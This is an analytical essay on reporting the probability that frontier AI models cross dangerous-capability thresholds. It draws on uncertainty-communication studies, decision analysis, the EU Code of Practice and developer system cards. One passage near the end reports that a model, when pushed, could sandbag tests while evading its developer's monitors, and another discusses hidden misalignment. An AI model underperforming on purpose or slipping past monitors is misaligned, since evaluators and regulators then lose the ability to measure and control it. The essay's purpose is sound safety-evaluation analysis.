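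Time horizons are also hard to measure when models succeed too often. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The results give a useful lower bound on the model's ability but almost no upper bound.

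A trend in these measurements can look better established than it is. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend, and an evaluator who had treated that range as a prediction interval for future progress would have been too confident.

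### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, so testing them requires comparing people with and without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the main sequence for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

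Because there were only nine completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

| Success rate with AI divided by success rate without it | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-task sequence, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three-task sequence, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
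| A typical task of this kind, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The estimate for the sequence changes from a reduction to an increase when the analysis includes data from the other tasks. Neither result is a mistake. The model assumes that performance on one task provides some information about performance on the others, and the researchers need such an assumption to learn much from so few completions.

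The lack of a significant difference in the main result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and superforecasters in a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At the much lower rate observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result would therefore occur about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. An evaluator who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after seeing this result.

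The 1.42 estimate can give a probability more directly. If the uncertainty around it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles the success rate on a typical task. If a threshold required a doubling, 13% would be the probability of meeting it, but only for the models, people and conditions in the trial.

An evaluator concerned about a newer model and a determined attacker would need to adjust this estimate. The participants used models from mid-2025, which often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. More skilled users or better models might do better. An attacker might also find the work harder, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues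 warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 doesn't account for these differences.

### What the statistical guidance covers

Evaluators now have more help with the first two steps. AISI developed HiBayES, a method that accounts for how evaluation data are grouped, with repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, so that three attempts at each of ten tasks don't count as 30 independent pieces of evidence. The statistical models that NIST describes work similarly. They can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions, which helps an evaluator decide whether to add more runs or more tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of broader guidance for automated tests.

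The International Network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals, and to choose a measure that suits their purpose. The choice of measure can matter more than the interval. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both figures describe the same ability, but the 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily keep trying.

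The International Network's guidance explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. It also refers evaluators elsewhere for the problems of testing agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, as in AISI's simulated attacks). An evaluator can follow all of the guidance and still have only a well-calculated success rate and a list of reasons to doubt that the rate applies. To turn these into a probability such as 8%, they have to estimate how likely it is that the tests missed the ability, and defend that estimate without a formula.

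## How decision-makers respond to numbers and ranges

An evaluator who has settled on 8% still has to choose how to report it, and readers may respond to the format as well as to the probability. Researchers have tested this by giving different people the same forecast in different formats. Their experiments measure whether readers trust the number and its source, understand it, make better decisions with it, and interpret it in a way that suits them. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a developer may trust an evaluator completely and still treat "2% to 20%" as "about 2%".

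### Percentages in place of words

Critics of numerical probabilities in intelligence work worry that a figure such as "65%" looks more scientific than it is and encourages officials to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel. All read about a plan to rescue hostages, and those at the National War College also read about a drone strike and a plan to support local forces against insurgents. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 1,458 people recruited online did the same.

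| Readers | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when percentages replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | all | −0.10 (not significant) |
| The same officials | hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 |
| 199 officials, Air University | hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | all | −0.45 |

Percentages didn't make readers more eager to act. They also didn't raise support for the versions with good odds, as they should have if they had only made the analysts more convincing. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 when probabilities were given in words to 4.11 when they were given as percentages. Readers were slightly more confident in their own choices with percentages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

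These scenarios have no right answer, so the experiment measured caution rather than the quality of decisions. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the percentages led readers to weigh the risks more carefully or just discouraged readers.

Another possible explanation is that people who read the verbal version pictured a safer mission. In the neutral hostage scenario, the numerical version gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance of rescuing them alive if they were, or 52% overall. The verbal version used "likely" and "very likely", which an earlier survey found people usually take to mean about 69% and 85%, or 59% overall. The gap is larger for the risk of harming civilians, which was 35% in the numerical version and "unlikely" in the verbal one, a word people usually take to mean about 16%.

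Words for small probabilities can exaggerate the risk. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review evidence that readers take terms meant for probabilities below 10% to mean much higher ones. Printing the official percentages beside the IPCC's likelihood terms raised agreement between readers' interpretations and the official meanings from 28% to 54%, but readers still often misunderstood the terms. People are also poor judges of whether they have understood each other, so a regulator who feels sure of what a forecaster means by "very unlikely" may be wrong.

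In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had officials make their own estimates on 35 questions about world affairs, and those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. Answers given as percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for answers given in words, and their Brier penalties were 14% higher. Among the better half of participants, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Training may help with such errors. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

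### A range beside the number

An evaluator who reports 8% may hesitate to add a range in case it makes readers trust the number less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who each read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average ratings.

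| | Estimate alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The caveat reduced trust in the number by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The range reduced it by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant, and left trust in the writers almost unchanged. In a second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number but not in the writers.

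A much larger study suggests that the small fall in trust is real. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some also read "range between 10% and 34%", a format much like an evaluator's "8% (2% to 20%)". The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, while a verbal caveat reduced both. Among 2,309 people in the UK, a range had a similarly small effect whether the number described current or predicted deaths.

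Kerr and colleagues also cite a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths instead of a single number reported less trust in scientists. That study replaced the number with a range, whereas the other two kept the number and added a range, which may explain the different result. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving both the number and a range.

Readers who learn that an estimate is shaky should trust it somewhat less, and their trust should fall further as the range widens. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment and found no significant difference in how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers trusted the number slightly more with the narrowest range than with the original one, but trust with the widest range didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that readers couldn't tell whether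 a range was wide for an unemployment figure. Someone reading "8% (6% to 10%)" may likewise react much as they would to "8% (2% to 20%)", unless the evaluator explains the difference.

### Forecasts given as probability ranges

The experiments closest to the evaluator's choice are in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010). In its three studies, people read invented intelligence forecasts that contained a written case and a numerical probability, given as either a single number or a range. In one study, readers thought the range was more useful for making a decision when the probability was higher, and the single number more useful when it was lower. This slightly favours a single number for an evaluator reporting a probability of 8%, although it shows only what readers found useful, not whether they chose well.

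Readers looking back on a forecast tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. Suppose one evaluator reports "8%" and another "2% to 20%", and the model turns out to meet the threshold. The second evaluator may get less blame, even though both thought this outcome unlikely. An evaluator who fears criticism therefore has a reason to give ranges whether or not they help the reader.

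Readers seem to find single numbers and ranges equally credible before the outcome is known. Dhami and Mandel report no difference in first impressions of people who expressed uncertainty in words, single numbers or numerical ranges. But people reading about food safety preferred single numbers to ranges. Some policymakers have also asked for single numbers, though they may find them easier to use rather than more credible.

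### Whether people follow uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between advisors, most preferred one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. An evaluator can therefore sound confident about the analysis while reporting an uncertain result.

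In 12 later studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…?*, measured whether people followed the advice. Most participants predicted sports results and were paid for accuracy. They made a prediction, saw one from a statistical model or a human advisor, and usually had to choose which to submit. For example, the model might predict 45 points in a football game, and half the participants would also learn that it gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People chose the model's or advisor's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. This increase appeared in nine of the ten sports studies and was statistically significant in five.

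Whether this improved their decisions depended on the advice. The model's predictions were usually better than the participants' own, so following them helped. But in some conditions the researchers deliberately gave bad advice, and participants were no less likely to follow it when it came with an interval. The width of the interval made no difference either. A regulator could be slightly more willing to accept an evaluator's 8% estimate because it comes with a range, even if the tests behind it were poor.

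### Reading the end that suits

A range also leaves readers to decide which values inside it are most likely. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews influenced how they imagined probability was spread across a range. This effect remained after the researchers accounted for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, but weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear.

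In the running example, this could change a decision even if everyone accepts the endpoints. Suppose the evaluator reports only "2% to 20%". A developer who wants to release the model might assume that values near 2% are the most likely and that higher values are steadily less likely, which gives an average of 8%. A worried regulator might assume the reverse, which gives 14%. If safeguards cost 2 units, the break-even probability is 10%, so the developer would omit them and the regulator would require them, each believing that the report supported their choice.

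van der Bles and colleagues found that people's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted a fact, but not how they reacted to being told it was uncertain. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. People on opposite sides of an argument may lose the same amount of trust when they see a range, yet disagree about where in the range the truth lies. An experiment that measured only trust would miss this.

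People can misread a forecast without having a motive to do so. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy*, gave people forecasts that combined a written case with a numerical probability. Readers who were less comfortable with numbers saw the events as riskier and more likely than other readers did. A vivid account of a model breaking into a network might affect such readers similarly, even with "8%" printed beside it.

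### From survey respondents to safety staff and regulators

None of these experiments included questions about AI systems or tested safety staff or regulators. The military officers are the closest match to those groups, since they make high-stakes decisions in their work. The averages across all scenarios suggest that the officers reacted differently from the people recruited online, although Friedman and colleagues describe the two groups' reactions as much alike. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a 95% interval of −0.38 to +0.18 for the War College officials' change in support, which excludes the online group's −0.45. An effect found in the general public may therefore be weaker among professionals.

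The advice to quantify uncertainty probably applies best to regulators. Vague caveats reduced trust in the number across different topics and in a large international sample, and a caveat like "this could be somewhat higher" is even less useful to a regulator than to a newspaper reader. The small changes in trust are less informative about people who work together for years. A regulator who has seen an evaluator's earlier forecasts can judge the evaluator by that record, while most survey participants knew nothing about the source.

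Motivated reading may be a bigger problem in practice than these results suggest, because a developer with a release date to meet has more at stake than someone answering a survey. Skill with numbers didn't remove the effect. But safety staff can ask the evaluator what a range means, and clear explanations helped. An organisation can also have several people review a decision, which may expose a convenient reading unless they all want the same result.

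People may also respond differently to ranges for hidden facts than to ranges for future events. Rude (2023) predicts that experts will seem more credible when they give single numbers for questions people think are knowable, and ranges for questions people think depend on chance. Whether a model already meets a threshold is knowable in principle, so if this prediction is right, a range could make the evaluator look badly informed. The similar results for current and predicted COVID-19 deaths suggest the difference may be small.

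Regulators could run their own experiments, but they would struggle to detect effects as small as those in the advice studies. If about half of readers follow the advice, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference four times out of five takes about 4,400 independent choices for each format. Comprehension is much easier to test. An evaluator could give a draft to ten colleagues in other teams and ask each what probability they would use and what the range means. If four misread the range, the evaluator would know to rewrite the draft.

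### Ideal readers and real ones

An ideal reader, who ignores what doesn't matter and is never worse off for having more information, would want the 8%, the two cases behind it and their weights. They would also want unrounded figures, since Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made tournament forecasts less accurate. A real reader, however, may remember only the most convenient part of the report.

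This can reverse the choice of format, as the running example shows. Safeguards again carry a loss of 1 unit, and a free test can reveal whether 2% or 20% is right. A developer who receives only "8%" doesn't know that the test is worth running, so they add safeguards, for a loss of 1. A careful developer who receives the full report runs the test first, for an expected loss of 0.6. A developer looking for reassurance relies on the 2%, skips the test and omits the safeguards. Their expected loss is 1.6, because the probability is still 8%.

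If a share f of developers misuse the full report in this way, the average loss from sending it is

1.6f + 0.6(1 − f) = 0.6 + f.

The average loss with the full report is less than 1 as long as fewer than 40% of developers misuse it. If the test identifies the right case only 80% of the time, careful developers have an expected loss of 0.88, and the full report is better than "8%" alone only if fewer than one in six developers misuse it. If no further test is possible, the extra detail can't improve this decision, and any misuse makes the average loss higher than with "8%" alone.

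To reduce misuse without leaving out the detail, the evaluator could begin the report with "8%, taking everything into account" and then explain that 2% applies only if the tests brought out nearly all of the model's ability. Developers could also write down the probability they are using before they decide. If they wrote "2%", the evaluator would know that they had ignored the possibility that the tests fell short.

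## Reporting dangerous-capability results to developers and regulators

The case for reporting 8% alone was based on one decision with known losses, made by a reader who trusts the evaluator and uses the report once. Dangerous-capability results rarely meet all these conditions. They go to organisations with different amounts to lose, they often come from the company that wants to release the model, and people consult them again when the next model arrives.

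### One range, three recipients

Suppose the evaluator reports only "2% to 20%" to three organisations, each of which can take a precaution that costs 1 unit. A regulator counts the harm to everyone, and expects a loss of 100 units if an unprotected model meets the threshold. The developer would lose 20, as before, and a cloud company that hosts the model would lose 4.

| Recipient | Break-even probability | Expected loss without the precaution at 2% | At 8% | At 20% |
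|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1% | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Developer | 5% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Cloud company | 25% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

At every value in the range, the regulator should take the precaution and the cloud company should skip it. The worst-case rule, the regret rule and Levi's rule all give these answers, so neither recipient needs a single number or would gain anything by paying for more tests. The developer can't decide from the range alone, and needs either the single figure of 8% or a test that shows whether 2% or 20% is right.

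The range alone helps only readers whose break-even probability lies outside it. An evaluator seldom knows every reader's break-even probability, which is a reason to include the 8% as well.

A developer and a regulator can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. At 3%, the regulator would want safeguards and the developer would not, even if both trusted the evaluator completely, because they differ on whose losses count. A developer who expects to lose that argument may find it easier to dispute the probability.

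### Costs that are not fixed

Releasing a model adds less harm if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model. If half of the 20-unit loss would happen anyway, the developer's decision affects only 10 units. The break-even probability then rises from 5% to 10%, so the same 8% probability now supports leaving the safeguards out.

Some developers' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses for this situation. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the EU's AI Office told companies in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If a developer reports only that a risk is acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the model is unlikely to be dangerous or thinks the model adds little to the risk a rival has already created.

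The size of the loss may also depend on why the evaluator was wrong. If the tests missed a good part of the model's ability, the developer has probably prepared for a weaker model, and an attack could do more damage. Suppose a model that meets the threshold causes a loss of 20 units if the tests worked well and 50 if they didn't. The average of these losses, using the evaluator's weights of two thirds and one third, is 30 units. Multiplying by 8% gives an expected loss of 2.4, but the correct figure is

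(2/3 × 0.02 × 20) + (1/3 × 0.20 × 50) = 3.6.

If safeguards cost 3 units, the developer should add them. The first calculation led to the opposite conclusion because it gave too little weight to the larger loss, which occurs if the tests fell short. That case accounts for five sixths of the 8%. The 8% is still the right probability, but a recipient can't combine it correctly with the losses without knowing which case most of it comes from.

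### Reports that people use again

A regulator may receive ten reports in a year, each giving a different model an 8% chance of meeting a dangerous-capability threshold. The expected number of models that meet the threshold is 0.8, but the regulator may also need to know how likely it is that at least one does, or how many could at once.

| | Models independent | Same doubt about the tests for all ten |
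|---|---|---|
| At least one meets the threshold | 57% | 42% |
| At least three meet it | 4% | 11% |

The second column assumes that the tests either worked well on all ten models or missed a good part of the ability in all ten. This makes it less likely that at least one model meets the threshold, but more likely that several do. A regulator deciding how many emergency teams to train would care about that difference, and a single number for each model doesn't show it.

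Reports also go out of date. An 8% estimate made in June may be wrong by September because someone has built better tools for the same model. The evaluator can't foresee every change but can list the assumptions the estimate depends on.

### A developer reporting on its own model

A developer assessing whether its own model meets a dangerous-capability threshold can easily protect itself in two ways. It can report "0% to 60%" if it fears being proved wrong, since hardly any later finding could contradict so wide a range, or it can report 4% if it fears a burdensome requirement. If the model then turns out to meet the threshold, that doesn't prove the 4% was dishonest, because events with a probability of 4% sometimes happen.

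Fines based on a proper scoring rule could help in principle, but they work badly near a legal limit. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever the reported probability exceeds 10%, and a developer who believes 12% would save 1 unit by avoiding them. Reporting 10% instead raises the developer's expected Brier penalty by only 0.02², or 0.0004, so the regulator would have to charge more than 2,500 units per point of penalty to make underreporting unprofitable. At that rate, a developer who honestly reported 12% would owe about 1,900 units if the model met the capability threshold, far more than the 1 unit it could have saved by underreporting.

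For a developer who believes the probability is 10.5%, the rate would have to be 40,000. No rate is high enough for every belief above the limit, though a misstatement of half a percentage point does little harm. Choosing the decision rule at random, as Singh and colleagues propose, doesn't solve this either, because a developer who can only add or omit safeguards has too few actions for the scheme to work.

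Outside testing is more promising. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the provisions for the most advanced models in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, unless a similar model has already proved safe enough. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If a developer chose a convenient 4%, outsiders may therefore soon show that it was too low, but only after the model is on the market.

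Without such checks, readers have to rely on the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that trust is the central principle of Anthropic's safety policy because the company can change it at any time. He still values the company's regular risk reports. A company's promise to be candid has some value, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much to adjust an 8% estimate that falls just under a limit.

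### Mean or upper bound under a 10% limit

A rule requiring safeguards above 10% is incomplete unless it specifies whether the threshold applies to a forecast's mean or its upper value. In the running example, the mean is 8% and the upper value is 20%, so the developer must add safeguards only if the rule uses the upper value.

The table gives the expected loss for the developer and the public together, then for the developer alone if other people bear all the harm. The last column assumes that a free test reveals which case is right and that the regulator sees the result.

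| Rule | Figure that counts | Safeguards | Total expected loss | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8% | not required | 1.6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Upper bound | 20% | required | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The upper-bound rule gives the better total here only because the limit is above the break-even probability of 5%. A mean rule with a 5% limit would also require safeguards. If the harm were 10 units instead of 20, the limit would equal the break-even probability. The mean rule would then lead to an expected loss of 0.8 units, while the upper-bound rule would require safeguards that cost 1 unit, which is 0.2 more.

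The last two columns show another reason to prefer the upper-bound rule, which is that it gives the developer more incentive to test. The developer already fails under this rule, so it must adopt safeguards while the doubt remains, and a test has a two-thirds chance of freeing it from that requirement. Under the mean rule it is better off not testing, because it already passes and a test has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 20% and making safeguards compulsory.

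But the upper-bound rule can discourage evaluators from considering unlikely dangers. Suppose an evaluator notices a far-fetched way in which the model might be dangerous, gives it a 1% chance of being real, and thinks the model would then be 60% likely to meet the threshold. The mean rises from 8% to about 8.5%, while the upper bound rises from 20% to 60%. An evaluator whose client wants a low upper bound therefore has an incentive not to look for such cases.

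The rule also has to define "upper bound" by a fixed confidence level, because otherwise a developer could change the result by choosing the level. If the upper bound is the value that the evaluator is 60% sure a later estimate won't exceed, it is 2% in the running example, because the 2% case has a two-thirds chance of being right. At the 90% level, it is 20%.

A regulator could use the mean to decide whether the model needs safeguards on present evidence, and require the developer to test further before release if the upper bound exceeds the limit. In the running example, this leads to a test and an expected loss of 0.6, lower than under either rule without a test. The developer would have to register the tests in advance, because otherwise it could run several and report the most reassuring result.

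### Risk estimates under the European Code

Companies sign the Code voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers or in words. The Code gives three examples:

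- a score such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact
- a matrix in numbers, such as "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage"

None of these is a single probability, although a provider could argue that a single probability is an adequate format. The "X-Y%" is probably a fixed band, like those on the intelligence agencies' scale, rather than a description of the provider's state of mind. Such bands can be very uninformative when combined. If a provider puts a risk at 5–20% and the damage at €10–100 million, the expected damage could be anywhere from €0.5 million to €20 million.

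Under Measure 4.1, providers decide whether a risk is acceptable using measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. They must add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. These are the doubts behind the evaluator's 20% case. The measure requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size or whether it applies to a mean or an upper bound. If the limit is 10%, a provider that estimates its risk at 8% passes with a margin of 1 percentage point but fails with a margin of 3.

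Before release, the provider must justify its margin in a report to the AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office therefore has grounds to ask for the numbers behind a verdict, even if the provider described the risk in words.

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code, providers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Because a date is a quantity, the interval score can reward an honest range such as "January to December 2027", but only if the provider states how confident it is in that range, for example 50% or 95%.

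Providers may also draw on aggregate forecasts and on estimates they produce with other companies. Combining these forecasts needs care because each company is forecasting a different event. Suppose three providers give 10%, 30% and 60% as the probability that their own next model will exceed the tier within a year. The average, 33%, is the expected share of the three models that will exceed it. A regulator who wants to be ready for the first such model needs the probability that at least one will exceed the tier, which is about 75% if the three events are independent. Without that assumption, it can be anything from 60% to 100%.

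When companies forecast together, one company's mistake can spread to the others, as in a panel whose members have all read the same analysis. The companies could avoid some of this by each making a private estimate first, as experts do in the IDEA protocol.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Developers mostly publish verdicts rather than probabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced, without giving a probability, that early test results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent.

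Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

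This evidence is much closer to the threshold than a benchmark score is, but it still takes some interpretation. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two evaluators could agree on everything Astra did but disagree about whether it amounts to "many". The company has to define these terms before anyone can give a useful probability.

"Cannot rule out" works like an upper-bound rule, since the company acts on a possibility it hasn't excluded. That seems sensible when the precautions are temporary and the harm could be severe. But the phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 70%, so a regulator can't tell from it how much OpenAI learned in August. Moving from 10% to 95% takes evidence that is 171 times as likely if the model meets the threshold as if it doesn't. Starting from 70%, the ratio is only about 8. Knowing the starting probability would help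 the regulator judge how much a few weeks of extra testing could reveal about the next model.

### Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. It also concludes that the model hasn't crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

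The company doesn't seem to use the same standard of proof for each threshold. In summarising an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treats capable models as passing to be on the safe side. Its verdict that Opus 5.5 doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold looks more like a best judgement, based on specific weaknesses that experts found. The model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes relied on the abstracts of scientific papers and misrepresented them, and made errors that users without expertise missed.

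There may be good reasons for this, such as greater harm from wrongly restricting biology research. Anthropic also applies stricter biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 than to some weaker models, which reduces the harm a mistaken verdict could do. But a reader who sees "treated as CB-1" and "not CB-2" side by side could easily assume that Anthropic required the same certainty for both.

The verdict on AI research comes with more figures. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test based on engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. METR's testing was consistent with the verdict, and Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI. The gap of 29 points is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how sure Anthropic is about the 85%. If its uncertainty about the right mark followed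 a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, there would be about a 0.2% chance that the right mark was at or below the model's score. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance would be about 7%. (These standard deviations are invented.)

In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reviewed an earlier model and complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from another, so the company was relying on impressions. The internal test is better in that it leaves room for a higher score. A company that relies on expert judgement could still report that judgement as a probability.

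Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihoods in words in its section headings. One heading describes a severe and widespread form of hidden misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "very unlikely". Four supporting claims under that heading use the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that the misalignment exists, and each of four findings is half as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. The probability falls to 2.6% if the findings are independent. If all four depend on the same test and together count as only one finding, it falls only to 18%. Readers need to know how the arguments overlap, and they can't learn this from words like "moderate" and "strong" alone.

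In August, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The new rating combines likelihood and strength of evidence, as the National Security Agency's "moderate confidence" does.

### What readers can't learn from a verdict

If a developer declares that a model doesn't meet a threshold whenever it thinks this is more likely than not, models with a 1%, 8% and 45% chance of meeting the threshold would all get the same verdict. In the running example, their expected losses without safeguards are 0.2, 1.6 and 9 units, so a recipient with a 5% break-even probability would want safeguards for the second and third models but not the first.

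A verdict also includes a judgement, usually unstated, about how much risk of a false "no" is worth accepting. If the developer made that judgement, a regulator who relies on the verdict accepts the developer's break-even probability along with its evidence.

Verdicts also make changes over time hard to follow. The probability for successive models could rise from 5% to 15% to 40% without changing the verdict, and the eventual "meets" would look sudden. A verdict can also stay the same because the threshold moved. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so readers comparing verdicts need to check which version each one used.

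A "does not meet" verdict is especially hard to assess when a model might hide its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. According to a note added on 9 September, an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. These findings are a reason to give more weight to the possibility that tests of similar models missed a capability, though they don't show that Astra hides its abilities on its own initiative. Readers can't tell from a bare verdict whether the evaluators gave that possibility more weight.

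One clear advantage of verdicts is that staff know what to do when a model meets a threshold, whereas they would have to discuss how to respond to a probability of 8%. A company can keep that advantage by publishing the verdict with the probability and the limit it used, such as "8%, below our limit of 10%, so we treat the model as not meeting the threshold".

### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

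The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI shouldn't enter policy discussions at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction estimates have neither kind of support, so they are personal judgements that look more scientific than they are. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at judging events that are rare or have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

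Their point about records is strongest for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is, so it barely distinguishes them even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

The probability that a model meets a capability threshold is a more ordinary forecast. Evaluators have test results and earlier models to compare, and the answer may come within weeks, as it did with Astra. If an evaluator gave 8% to each of 30 unrelated models and the forecasts were right, there would be only an 8% chance that none met the threshold. That result would suggest that 8% was too high. For now, so few models have reached the highest thresholds that no evaluator has much of a track record in forecasting them.

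Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies more strongly to the loss than to the probability. The developer's estimate of 20 units depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model and how much damage would follow, and there are few past cases on which to base either judgment. If the loss could be anywhere from 5 to 100 units, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 20% down to 1%. A probability of 8% falls within that range, so it doesn't settle the decision even if it is well supported.

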